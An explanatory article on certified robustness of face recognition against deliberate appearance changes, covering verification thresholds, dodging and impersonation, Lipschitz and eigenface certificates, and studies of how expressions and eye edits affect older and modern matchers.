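# Certified robustness of face recognition to deliberate changes of appearance

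## How a face check decides, and what a robustness certificate promises

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to confirm or discover who someone is. Phones use it in place of a passcode, border gates to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police to search databases of known people. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. The best systems now miss 0.13% of the people they should find when they search border photographs against a gallery of 12.4 million, as Kim, Jain and Liu report in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025).

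Figures of this kind describe ordinary travellers, not people trying to defeat the check. A grimace, a pair of glasses or a layer of makeup changes how a face looks to a camera, and a person can use such changes on purpose to escape recognition or to pass as somebody else. Engineers usually measure resistance to manipulation by trying attacks and counting how many succeed. Certified robustness replaces the count with a proof that, for a given image, no change within a precisely stated set can alter the decision. Researchers developed these proofs for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and have only begun to adapt them to faces.

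### From a photograph to a yes or no

At enrolment, the system takes an image of the person, called the reference, and stores a compact numerical record of it for later comparison. When the person is checked, a camera captures a new image, called the probe, which goes through several stages before the system makes a decision.

A detector first finds the face in the picture and draws a box around it. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates, scales and crops the picture until they sit in standard positions. In Yang, Yang and colleagues' *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, the resulting crop is 112 by 112 pixels. These stages matter a good deal to accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, report that better alignment raised the accuracy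 of FaceNet, an influential Google network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, cutting its errors by about two thirds.

A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers. One version of FaceNet produces 128 numbers and another network, VGG-Face, produces 4,096, according to *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on matching faces in encrypted form. Training pushes embeddings of the same person together and embeddings of different people apart. Everything visible affects the embedding, including scars, age and expression, and Kim and colleagues note that it is hard to work out afterwards which attribute contributed to a match. Most current systems also rescale each embedding to length one, so every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere and only its direction carries information.

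Comparing two faces therefore means measuring the angle between two directions, usually scored by its cosine, which is 1 when the embeddings coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The system accepts the probe if the score is above a threshold. Yang and colleagues computed the best threshold for each of 15 networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of test photographs. FaceNet's threshold, converted from their distance scale, is a cosine of about 0.42, so FaceNet treats two images as the same person whenever their embeddings are within about 65 degrees of each other. The limit for ArcFace, a later network, is about 74 degrees, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing which network produced it.

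The process described so far is verification, a one-to-one check of whether the probe and reference show the same person. Identification is a one-to-many search for the probe's identity in a gallery. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey, separates closed-set identification, where the person is certain to be in the gallery, from open-set identification, where the person may not be. A watchlist camera performs open-set identification. Most people who walk past are not on the list, so the system must be able to return no name.

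### Two errors, and who profits from each

A verification system can fail in two ways. It can accept images of two different people as the same person, a false match, or reject two images of the same person, a false non-match. Adjusting the threshold to make one error less common makes the other more common.

In an invented example, a system makes ten comparisons. Five pairs show the same person and score 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.38. Five pairs show different people and score 0.45, 0.31, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.03. With the threshold at 0.40, the system wrongly rejects the genuine pair at 0.38 and wrongly accepts the impostor pair at 0.45. Raising the threshold to 0.50 removes the false match, but two genuine pairs then fail. Lowering it to 0.30 lets every genuine pair pass, along with two impostor pairs. No threshold gets all ten right, because the two groups of scores overlap.

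Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from NIST, the American standards institute that tests such systems, suggests that a good setting for a phone might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and lock the owner out once in 100,000. If searching a gallery of 12.4 million entries were the same as running 12.4 million separate checks, that setting would produce about 1,240 false matches for every probe. NIST cautions that real search systems are more complicated than this, and it scores them with separate rates for false positive and false negative identifications. Still, the rough calculation shows why an open-set search needs a much stricter threshold than a phone does.

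The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker tries to cause one. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, a person alters their appearance so that the system fails to match them with their own reference. This is a false non-match, and its natural use is to evade surveillance. In impersonation, the person seeks a false match with somebody else's reference, typically to get past a login or a gate. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder, which makes sense because a dodger can land anywhere on the sphere that is far enough from their own reference, while an impersonator has to land near someone else's.

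Moving the threshold cannot protect against both dodging and impersonation, because raising it makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. In the invented example, the genuine pair scores 0.47, so a dodger has to lower the score by 0.17 to reach a threshold of 0.30, but only by 0.07 to reach a threshold of 0.40. An impersonator who starts at 0.22 has to raise the score by 0.08 to reach the lower threshold and by 0.18 to reach the higher one. A certificate is calculated from these distances between score and threshold.

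### Small changes, worst-case changes

Research on deliberate manipulation of neural networks began with changes much subtler than a disguise. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network gets it wrong. Random noise of the same size almost never has this effect. The attacker tries to maximize the embedding distance to the reference when dodging recognition, or minimize it when impersonating someone. To do this, the attacker computes how the distance responds to each pixel, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. An attacker without access to the network can compute the changes on a substitute network, and they often work on the original too.

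The budget is most commonly measured in this literature by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, shifting every value by one step, which nobody would notice, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.76. If an ordinary spectacle frame covers 1,000 pixels and changes each of their colour values by 100 steps, the norm is about 21. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), a paper on certified image classifiers, evaluates its guarantees at a standard norm of 36/255, or about 0.14. The norm for the glasses is more than a hundred times larger, though the comparison is rough because the paper's pictures are much smaller than a face crop.

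### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) divides existing evaluations into those that run attacks and those that analyse the network formally.

An attack-based test, such as the one in *RobFR*, measures how often particular attacks succeed. A low success rate means that those attacks, run with that much effort, mostly failed, but it doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes a pattern that has repeated for a decade, in which someone proposes a defence and shows that it stops the known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. Even adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a network learns from attacked images, comes without a guarantee, because the attacks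 used in training only approximate the worst case.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's decision on a given input. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, describe it as a contest in which an adversary with the image and unlimited computing power runs every attack algorithm and fails. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about the network, but it does not cover changes outside the stated set.

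A certified network is not necessarily harder to fool in practice than an uncertified one. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may resist every attack anyone ever devises without there being a way to prove it, while a very simple classifier may have a valid proof that covers only tiny changes.

How can anyone prove something about every possible change at once? One widely used route limits how strongly the network can react. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input does. Change the image by an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, and the network's output moves by 0.1 at most. The property survives stacking. If no single layer can lengthen a change, a network built from such layers cannot lengthen it either, so engineers can enforce the condition layer by layer. (Another route, randomized smoothing, averages the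 model's answers over many noisy copies of the image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.)

For a classifier the proof takes a few lines. The network gives each category a score and picks the highest. Suppose an attacker changes the image by an amount r. The list of scores moves by at most r in total, and the most damaging way to spend that movement is to lower the leading score and raise the runner-up by r/√2 each. The gap between them then shrinks by √2 · r. As long as r is smaller than the gap divided by √2, the leader stays in front:

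certified radius = (top score − second score) / √2

The certified radius is the largest size of change the certificate covers. With scores of 2.1 and 1.7, the gap is 0.4 and the radius is about 0.28, so no change within that radius can flip the answer, however it alters the pixels. The smallest change that would flip the answer may be larger than the radius suggests. Finding its exact size is computationally intractable for large networks of the usual kind, so a certificate gives a radius that is certain to be safe.

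Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a model both decides correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. To certify an image at a radius of 36/255, a 1-Lipschitz classifier needs a score gap of about 0.20. If it labels 80 of 100 test images correctly and 60 of those have a gap at least that wide, its certified accuracy at that radius is 60%.

The decision must also be correct, because a certificate proves only that it is stable, and a wrong decision can be stable too. If a face system already accepts a stranger's unaltered photograph, a certificate for that pair guarantees that the system will keep accepting the stranger under every small change the certificate covers.

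### What to ask of a certificate for faces

To interpret a certificate for face recognition, a reader needs to know which changes it covers, which decision it protects and which part of the system it applies to.

The set of changes is usually a ball in the ℓ2 norm, which contains every alteration up to a given size. This includes a vast number of faint pixel patterns that no one could wear, and may well exclude a smile. The alternative is to describe changes by what they do to the face. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* takes this approach in its attacks, which search for altered versions of a face that keep the person's identity but cause the network to miss the match. A certificate over semantic changes would be closer to what people do in front of a camera, but it is harder to obtain because it requires a mathematical definition of changes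 such as a smile.

A verification certificate covers one probe, one reference and one threshold. When the system accepts a genuine pair, the certificate rules out dodging by any change in the allowed set. When the system rejects a pair of different people, the certificate rules out impersonation of that one reference by any change in the set, but it doesn't rule out a match with someone else in the gallery. If the operator adjusts the threshold, they must recompute the radius.

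A robustness proof normally starts from the aligned crop. A proof about the embedding network alone does not cover face detection or alignment, which matters because glasses or a twisted mouth can also change where the detector draws its box and where the alignment software places the landmarks.

The classifier formula doesn't apply directly to faces, for two reasons that Paik and colleagues set out. The formula needs a fixed list of categories with a score for each, and face verification has none. It checks whether one similarity lies above or below a threshold. A network may well learn by sorting the people in its training set into categories, but the traveller at the gate was almost certainly not among them, so a guarantee about those categories would not cover the decision to let that traveller through.

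The other obstacle is the rescaling to length one. A 1-Lipschitz network limits how far the raw embedding can move, but the decision depends on how far it turns. A movement of 0.5 can turn an embedding of length 10 by at most about 3 degrees, but it can turn one of length 1 by up to 30 degrees. A bound that is reassuring for one face can therefore be nearly useless for another. Paik and colleagues proved that the 1-Lipschitz condition is still enough to certify a face comparison, with a radius that grows with the length of the raw embedding.

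## Expressions against geometric and eigenface matchers

Two older kinds of face matcher are simple enough that a reader can work out the effect of an expression by hand. Geometric matchers compare measurements of the face, and eigenface matchers compare whole images, each reduced to a short list of coordinates. The eigenface matcher can also be certified with very little theory. It avoids both obstacles that Paik and colleagues describe, because it compares a probe directly with references and never rescales the result to length one.

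### Measuring the face

A geometric matcher compares distances and ratios between facial landmarks. In the 1960s, Woodrow Bledsoe had operators mark the corners of the eyes and mouth, the tip of the nose and the point of the chin on photographs. A computer then classified each face by the normalized distances among the marks, as Turk recounts in *Interactive-Time Vision* (1991), the thesis on the eigenface method. Kanade's system located landmarks automatically, reduced each photograph to sixteen distances, areas and angles, and compared these with the values for a known set of people. In the early 1990s, Roberto Brunelli and Tomaso Poggio built another geometric matcher and found that comparing patches of the images directly gave better results.

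Turk points out that makeup does not change where the features are, so it should leave a geometric matcher unaffected, while it slightly alters an eigenface description. But expressions can move the features that a geometric matcher measures. Shouting, for example, moves the corners of the mouth and the point of the chin, which are among the landmarks Bledsoe used.

In this invented example, a matcher records three measurements in units of the distance between the eyes, so that a closer photograph of the same face still matches.

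| | Mouth width | Mouth height | Nose to chin | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Same person, shouting | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Stranger, at rest | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.12 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared differences. For the shouting image, the differences are −0.10, 0.60 and 0.40, whose squares add up to 0.53, giving a distance of 0.73. This image shows the right person but is six times as far from the reference as the stranger's image, so any verification threshold that accepts it would also accept the stranger.

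If the gallery holds the neutral images of both people and the probe is the shouting image, a search still returns the correct name, by a margin of 0.01. The probe is 0.728 from its own reference, and it is 0.738 from the stranger's because the stranger's mouth was closed too.

A designer could leave out the measurements that expressions disturb most. Without mouth height and nose-to-chin distance, only mouth width remains, where the shouting person and the stranger each differ from the reference by 0.10. The matcher then no longer ranks the stranger as the closer match, but it cannot distinguish the two. To work, it needs enough measurements from parts of the face that stay still.

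The matcher is also sensitive to errors in its unit of measurement, the distance between the eyes. If the landmark software places the eyes 10% too close together, every other measurement grows by a factor of 1/0.9. The person in the reference photograph, with their face at rest and otherwise unchanged, then measures 0.89, 0.33 and 1.22. These measurements are 0.15 from the person's own record, again farther than the stranger's.

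### Comparing whole images

Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland, at MIT, used eigenfaces to match faces without geometric measurements. An eigenface matcher treats an image as a list of brightness values, so a grey picture of 128 by 128 pixels is a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. Pictures of faces resemble one another and occupy only a small part of that space, so a much shorter list is enough to tell them apart. The matcher compares faces by this shorter list, which contains their coordinates along the main directions of variation in a set of training images.

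Training starts from a set of aligned face images. The software averages them pixel by pixel to get a mean face, then subtracts it from each image, leaving each image's differences from the mean. It then finds the direction along which these differences spread out most. Each later direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. These directions are called principal components. Each has one value per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. Turk and Pentland called them eigenfaces because the pictures look like ghostly faces.

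To compute the directions, Turk would ordinarily need the eigenvectors of a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix. But M training images have at most M − 1 useful directions, and he can compute them all from an M by M matrix. His sixteen training faces therefore needed only a 16 by 16 matrix, and he kept the seven or eight eigenfaces that accounted for the most variation.

To describe a new image, the software subtracts the mean face, multiplies what is left by each eigenface pixel by pixel, and adds up the products:

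coordinate k = eigenface k · (image − mean face)

With seven eigenfaces, the face becomes a list of seven numbers. The system stores a similar list for every enrolled person, averaged over one or more reference images, and measures the straight-line distance from the probe's list to each stored list. It returns the nearest person if that distance is below a threshold and "unknown" otherwise.

Any picture, even one of a chair, has coordinates that might fall close to somebody's reference. So the matcher also rebuilds the image from the mean face and the eigenfaces, and measures how much of the original is missing from the reconstruction. This measure is called the distance from face space. In one of Turk's illustrations, two face images scored 29.8 and 58.5, while an image that looked nothing like a face scored 5,217.4.

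An open mouth shifts the coordinates because it puts a dark opening where the neutral image has lips and skin. Suppose the opening darkens 1,000 pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one eigenface has the value −0.02 at each of those pixels. The coordinate along that eigenface then rises by 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 6. If an eigenface is zero around the mouth, its coordinate does not change. How far an expression moves a face therefore depends on whether the training images varied in the same region.

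The part of the change that the eigenfaces do not capture affects the second check, which measures distance from face space. The darkening has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √1,000, or about 9.5, which squares to 90. The eigenface in the example accounts for 36 of that. If no other eigenface responds and the neutral image lies exactly in face space, the remaining 54 puts the shouting image √54, or about 7.3, away from face space. A strict limit on that distance would reject the image as not a face, which would help a person avoiding a watchlist camera but not a traveller at a gate.

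Turk trained a separate set of eigenfaces on pictures of one person with a range of expressions, and the system reliably told the smile from the frown. His recognition experiments did not vary expression. They used sixteen people photographed at three head sizes, three head orientations and three lighting conditions. When the system had to name every face, it was right 88% of the time across changes of lighting, 65% across changes of orientation and 55% across changes of size. He describes eigenfaces as "not very sensitive to small changes in expression" and recommends enrolling several images of each person with some variety of expression and lighting, but his experiments give no figure for either point.

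### What happened when people pulled faces

In *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001) reported figures for expression. They had expected expression to cause difficulty, and the results surprised them.

The study tested an eigenface matcher alongside two others. The Fisherface method starts from principal components but also uses the identities of the training images to favour directions that separate people over directions in which pictures merely vary. FaceIt, a leading commercial product of the time, analysed many small regions of the face separately. The probes came from the Cohn-Kanade database, which contains 105 people showing happiness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness, and the AR database, which contains 116 people who posed with a neutral face, a smile, an angry look and a scream.

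Every search compared an expressive frontal photograph with a gallery of neutral ones. For eigenfaces and Fisherfaces, the researchers trained on half of the people, using images from all the conditions, and tested on the other half. They marked the pupils and the tip of the nose by hand, so errors by landmark software did not affect those two results. Each figure is the share of searches that returned the right person.

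| Probe images | Eigenfaces | Fisherfaces | FaceIt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn-Kanade, six emotions | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| AR, smile | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| AR, anger | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| AR, scream | 39% | 60% | 76% |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the algorithms were robust to changes of expression "with some notable exceptions". The clearest exception is the scream, which cut eigenface recognition to less than half its rate for a smile. They also list mouth deformation and narrowed or closed eyes as continuing problems. The eigenface matcher's 78% on the Cohn-Kanade emotions looks like a lesser exception, since the other two matchers got 97% on the same pictures.

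Half of the AR database is only 58 people, so if each contributed one scream, the eigenface figure of 39% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. That is far too small to explain the gap from 87%. Random guessing among 58 people would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the photographs of screams kept a good deal of information about who was in them.

A second eigenface matcher had similar trouble. Gross, Shi and Cohn, in a shorter paper also called *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, tested a version from MIT that works on the difference between two images. It uses principal components to estimate how probable that difference would be if the images showed the same person and if they showed different people. It recognised 41% of the screams, almost the same share as the plain version. The two matchers disagreed on milder expressions. The MIT version got 94% on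 Cohn-Kanade, where the plain one got 78%, but only 72% on the AR smiles and 67% on the angry faces. The two papers also prepared the images differently, so the exact figures for mild expressions are less reliable than the finding that both matchers did poorly on screams.

Gross and colleagues suggest that a smile impairs recognition much less than a scream because most expressions deform mainly the lower face and leave enough unchanged around the eyes and forehead, while a scream alters both halves. Their own experiments with covered faces fit this explanation for FaceIt, which still recognised 81% of people whose scarf hid the lower face but only 10% of people in sunglasses. Eigenfaces recognised 27% of people in scarves and 48% in sunglasses. The explanation is therefore less convincing for eigenfaces, the matcher most affected by the scream, which evidently either relied a good deal on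 the lower face or was disrupted by the large block of unfamiliar pixels that a scarf introduces.

When the gallery came from one AR session and the probes from another two weeks later, recognition fell by about 18% for eigenfaces and FaceIt and 22% for Fisherfaces, averaged over all but the three worst conditions. For FaceIt, this drop was larger than the one caused by a smile or an angry look.

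These results qualify the claim that expressions defeat older face recognition. Ordinary expressions mostly did not. An extreme expression defeated eigenfaces in more than half of cases, but FaceIt still succeeded in three out of four. However, the tests may overstate the matchers' robustness. They were all closed-set searches, and the shouting example shows that a search can succeed where a fixed threshold would fail. The volunteers were also posing for a database and had no reason to look for the expression that worked best, as someone trying to avoid recognition might.

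The experiments also don't show how expressions would affect a matcher like Kanade's. Gross and colleagues expected expressions to harm geometry-based algorithms more than ones that treat the face as a whole, because expressions move the features. But they did not test a matcher built on landmark distances. FaceIt was the closest in their classification, and it did best on the scream.

### Moving the eyes

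Poster (2015), in *Digital Eye Modification*, tested geometry directly by editing photographs to move the eyes slightly. These changes are not expressions, and no one could make them in front of a camera. But they separate the effect of changing part of the picture from the effect of changing where the software locates the face, which the expression studies mix together.

The photographs came from a database of 40 people with ten frontal images each. Poster used standard software to find the eyes, which worked on 235 of the 400 images. He then shifted the pixels around each eye by a set fraction of the gap between the two eye regions and smoothed the edges. Some edits moved the eyes closer together or farther apart, some raised one eye and lowered the other, and some did both. He ran eigenfaces, Fisherfaces and a texture-based method called local binary patterns on the edited images.

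Without an alignment step, the edits barely affected recognition. Eigenfaces recognised 69.0% of the untouched images and 70.2% of those in which each eye had moved inward by a quarter of the gap between the eyes, with one also moved up and the other down. Accuracy was about 70% even for the most extreme edits. The slight rise probably reflects selection, because the edited set contains only images in which the software had found the eyes.

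Poster then had the software align the faces by their eyes, as a practical system would. With three training images per person, the same moderate edit reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 42.0% for eigenfaces, from 83.9% to 47.9% for Fisherfaces, and from 83.7% to 46.3% for local binary patterns. These are losses of 33 to 37 percentage points, or 43% to 45% of the original accuracy. The thesis reports this as a drop of 40% or more.

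Alignment made the difference because it spreads a local change over the whole face. When the eyes are closer together, the software enlarges the picture and crops it more tightly, and when one eye is higher, it rotates the picture to compensate. The nose, mouth and jaw then end up in the wrong place. The invented geometric matcher went wrong in the same way when its unit of measurement shrank by 10%. An expression could presumably do this too, if a squint or a raised brow changed where the software put the eyes, but Poster did not test that. Gross and colleagues marked the pupils by hand, so this could not have affected their eigenface results.

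Edits that spread the eyes apart also often stopped the software from finding the face at all. When the eyes were moved apart by the largest distance tested, with one higher than the other, the detector found the face and both eyes in 80 of 235 images. When the eyes were moved together by the same distance, it found them in 165.

Poster also tried training on edited photographs, which improved recognition of probes with the same edit but worsened it for other probes. When the training images had the moderate inward edit, eigenfaces recognised 74.9% of probes with that edit, about as many as in the ordinary case. They recognised 44.7% of unedited probes and 9.3% of those edited as far outward as possible.

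The thesis acknowledges several limitations. The database is small, its subjects were cooperative, and only 38 people had enough aligned images for the second test. Because the thesis used only one alignment method, it cannot cleanly separate the damage from misalignment from any effect of the moved eyes themselves.

### A certificate for eigenfaces

None of these studies computed a certificate, but the eigenface matcher has one that follows from the way it is built.

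Take two images, and call the difference between them d. The mean face cancels when one set of coordinates is subtracted from the other, so the coordinates differ by exactly the projection of d onto the eigenfaces. The eigenfaces have length one and stand at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

|d|² = |part of d within the eigenfaces|² + |part of d outside them|²

The part within the eigenfaces is how far the coordinates move, and it can't be larger than the whole. The projection is therefore 1-Lipschitz.

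Now suppose that the probe has coordinates a and that the gallery contains two references, g₁ and g₂, with g₁ the nearer. The answer changes when a crosses the set of points equally far from both, which is a flat boundary halfway between them. To find the distance to it, subtract the squared distance to g₁ from the squared distance to g₂. The terms in a² cancel, leaving a quantity that changes at a constant rate as a moves, and at most by 2|g₁ − g₂| per unit of movement. The shortest way to bring it down to zero is therefore

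certified radius = (|a − g₂|² − |a − g₁|²) / (2|g₁ − g₂|)

For example, if the references are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the probe is at (3, 2), the squared distances are 13 and 53. Dividing their difference, 40, by 20 (twice the distance between the references) gives a radius of 2. This is the probe's distance from the boundary, the vertical line x = 5.

With more people in the gallery, the radius is the smallest value the formula gives against any of them. Adding a third reference at (3, 8) to the example reduces the radius from 2 to about 1.35, even though the probe and its own reference are unchanged. An operator who enrols new people therefore has to recompute the certificates.

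This radius is exact, unlike the usual radius for a large neural network, and the attack that reaches it is easy to write down. The attack adds a blend of eigenfaces that points from g₁ towards g₂. Any such change larger than 2 alters the answer, provided that no pixel has to go darker than black or brighter than white. The attack also passes Turk's second check, because a blend of eigenfaces lies entirely within face space, so adding it doesn't change the image's distance from face space.

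Verification has a simpler formula. If the system accepts a probe whenever its distance from the reference g is below a threshold t, then

certified radius = | t − |a − g| |

With g at (0, 0) and a threshold of 5, the probe at (3, 2) is about 3.61 from g. The system accepts it, and no change smaller than 1.39 can make the system reject it. The system rejects a different person's probe at a distance of 7, and no change smaller than 2 can make the system accept it.

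When a check on distance from face space is added, a dodger only has to fail one of the two checks, so the radius is the smaller of the two margins. An impersonator who fails both checks has to correct both, and the two corrections are orthogonal. If the probe exceeds the limit on distance from the reference by 3 and the limit on distance from face space by 4, the smallest change that could succeed has a norm of √(3² + 4²), or 5.

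The formulas hold for the straight-line distance that Turk uses. Gross and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to movement along directions in which the training images varied little. A small change in the image can therefore produce a large change in the distance, so the threshold formula is not safe to use without modification. The search formula still holds if the numerator uses the weighted distances and the weights are applied to g₁ − g₂ in the denominator.

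A geometric matcher has a certificate of this kind only for its measurements. In the shouting example, the formula gives a radius of about 0.06 for the correct search result, so the result does not change as long as the three measurements change by less than that in total. A guarantee about images would also require a proven limit on how far a small change in the pixels can move the points that the landmark software finds, and the comparison of measurements does not provide one. The eigenface certificate has a similar gap. It starts from the aligned crop, so it does not cover errors introduced during alignment, such as those caused by Poster's moved eyes.

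### How large is a smile?

If a smile changes 1,000 pixels by 0.3 each, the same invented figures as for the open mouth, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.5. This is about 67 times the standard radius for certified classifiers, 36/255 or 0.14. Spread evenly over the same pixels, a change with a norm of 0.14 would alter each one by little more than 1/255.

Part of the gap comes from resolution. Many certified classifiers work on images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the same smile covers fewer pixels. Shrinking a 112 by 112 crop to that size leaves the smile with about 82 pixels and a norm of about 2.7, which is still 19 times the usual certified radius.

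The eigenface certificates in the invented examples are larger than 0.14, but they are also too small to cover the smile. Even a probe identical to its reference has a certified radius of only half the distance to the nearest other reference, which is 5 when the references are 10 apart. To certify that probe against a change of 9.5, every other person's reference would have to be at least 19 away. A certificate that large would also have to cover every other change of the same size, and some of those turn one person's picture into another's.

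A matcher can still recognise a smiling face when the smile exceeds the certified radius. Eigenfaces recognised 87% of the smiling faces in the AR database. The radius is calculated for the most damaging direction of change, and a smile usually takes some other direction. In the example with the probe at (3, 2), an expression that adds 6 to the first coordinate moves it to 9, past the boundary at 5. If the expression adds 6 to the second coordinate instead, the probe moves parallel to the boundary, and the answer stays the same however strong the expression is.

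Because the matcher is so simple, this can be turned into a guarantee for one particular smile. If a neutral photograph of a person fades gradually into a smiling one, the coordinates move in a straight line, so it is easy to calculate where, if anywhere, they cross the boundary. In the case where the smile adds 6 to the first coordinate, the answer is correct for the first third of the fade and wrong after that. However, a real face does not move this way. Halfway through a real smile, the corners of the mouth are roughly halfway to their final position, while halfway through a fade the picture shows two faint mouths, one on top of the other.

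## Deliberate appearance changes against modern recognition networks

An eigenface matcher measures only brightness, so it registers a smile as a change in brightness. A modern recognition network learns from millions of labelled photographs to discount some changes in a face, including real smiles.

How well a face recognition network handles a change in appearance depends on how the change comes about. Faces vary in ordinary ways without anyone intending it. A person who wants to avoid a match may pull a face or put on a disguise without knowing how the system will respond. A better-equipped attacker uses a network to compute what to change. Success rates measured in one of these situations do not apply to the others.

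### How a network learns to discount a smile

FaceNet is trained on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the squared distance between the two matching embeddings is smaller than the squared distance to the other person's embedding by at least a fixed margin. When the matching pair contains a neutral face and a smiling one, the network must give them similar embeddings to meet this condition.

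ArcFace and several later networks apply the margin to angles instead. During training, the network keeps one direction for each person in the training set, which acts as the centre for that person's photographs. It scores a photograph against every centre by the cosine of the angle between them, and training rewards a high score for the right person relative to everyone else. The angular margin makes this harder by adding a fixed angle m to the angle θ between the photograph and the right centre:

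score for the right person = cos(θ + m)

score for anyone else = cos(angle to that person's centre)

Suppose a photograph of a smiling woman lies 40 degrees from her own centre and 60 degrees from the nearest other one. Without a margin, the scores are 0.77 and 0.50, so the network already identifies her correctly. ArcFace usually adds a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, to the angle from her own centre, which lowers that score to 0.36. Training then treats the photograph as misclassified and keeps pulling it towards her centre until the angle is below about 31 degrees. Her neutral, laughing and frowning photographs must all meet the same requirement, so they end up in a narrow cone, and the network comes to rely on features that expressions don't change.

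Training lowers the average penalty over the images in the training set, so the network will probably treat a new face with a familiar expression like the faces it was trained on. This is not guaranteed, because the procedure does not limit where the network places a photograph outside that set.

The training images are also unevenly spread across expressions. In *Facial Expressions as a Vulnerability in Face Recognition*, Peña, Morales and colleagues (2020) labeled the expressions in six popular face datasets with commercial software and found that roughly 90% of the images were neutral or happy. In MS-Celeb-1M, the source of many ArcFace training sets, 4.6% of images showed disgust, 0.2% showed sadness and almost none showed fear.

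### Ordinary changes of expression and pose

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, tested 19 openly available networks and three commercial services on edited photographs. The photographs came from the 6,000 pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, half of which show the same person twice. Generative models altered the faces in ten ways, each at five strengths. The table gives the share of pairs that two of the networks and one of the services judged correctly, averaged over the five strengths.

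| Edit | FaceNet | AdaFace | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.23% | 99.83% | 99.75% |
| Mouth opened | 95.57% | 96.65% | 96.55% |
| Mouth closed | 95.68% | 96.69% | 96.47% |
| Eyes closed | 94.91% | 96.61% | 96.64% |
| Eyes opened | 95.64% | 96.71% | 96.72% |
| Head turned left | 95.95% | 96.79% | 96.71% |
| Face made older | 95.22% | 96.60% | 96.59% |
| Fringe and glasses | 94.80% | 99.31% | 98.85% |
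| Makeup | 98.32% | 99.70% | 99.28% |

AdaFace, whose margin adapts to image quality, had the best average of the 19. It lost a suspiciously uniform 3.0 to 3.4 percentage points on every edit of age, expression and pose. Opening the eyes lowered its score as much as closing them, although most people in these photographs presumably had their eyes open already.

The editing software may have caused much of the loss. It has to rebuild a photograph inside a generative model before it can change the expression, and the rebuilt face may not be quite the same person. Separate software added the glasses and makeup, and AdaFace lost far less on those. A test on photographs that had been rebuilt but not otherwise edited would separate the effect of rebuilding from the effect of the new expression. Kang and colleagues compared synthetic ageing with real photographs of people at different ages. AdaFace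 scored 96.48% and 96.60% on the synthetic younger and older faces, against 95.50% and 97.00% on the real ones. These similar scores suggest that the software didn't distort the ageing results much, but they don't show whether the same is true for an open mouth.

Even if the whole loss is real, ordinary expressions cause few errors in this test. But the test could understate the effect on dodging, because only half of the pairs show the same person. If every additional error were a missed match, a three-point loss in accuracy would mean about six more missed matches per hundred genuine pairs. Kang and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each dataset when testing the commercial services, whereas an operator has to set the threshold before knowing what expressions people will make.

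None of the services rejected an image because of an appearance edit. Gaussian pixel noise did far more damage. The services rejected between 49% and 90% of the noisy images, typically because they could not find a face, and AdaFace's accuracy on such images was 87.68%. A network can evidently handle an open mouth and still fail on graininess that would not hinder a person.

### Pulling a face

The idea that a look of disgust defeats face recognition comes from two 2020 studies. Peña and colleagues tested three networks on a laboratory database of 230 people, each photographed with a full set of posed expressions. Because the volunteers posed on request, their stronger expressions reasonably approximate a deliberate grimace. The researchers tested whether each person's neutral photograph matched the same person's expressive photograph more closely than any of about 31,000 photographs of other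 people.

| Expression compared with the neutral face | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ArcFace-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sadness | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Surprise | 89.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Fear | 84.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Anger | 77.3% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Disgust | 50.3% | 94.4% | 99.3% |

Expressions of disgust nearly halved the success rate of VGG16, the oldest design, but had almost no effect on the ArcFace-trained network, which scored at least 99.2% for every pairing of expressions in the study. The angular margin can't explain the whole difference, because the networks differ in depth and the ArcFace-trained one also had different training data and a different face detector. VGG16 and ResNet-50 shared a training set and a detector, but their scores on disgust still differed by 44 points.

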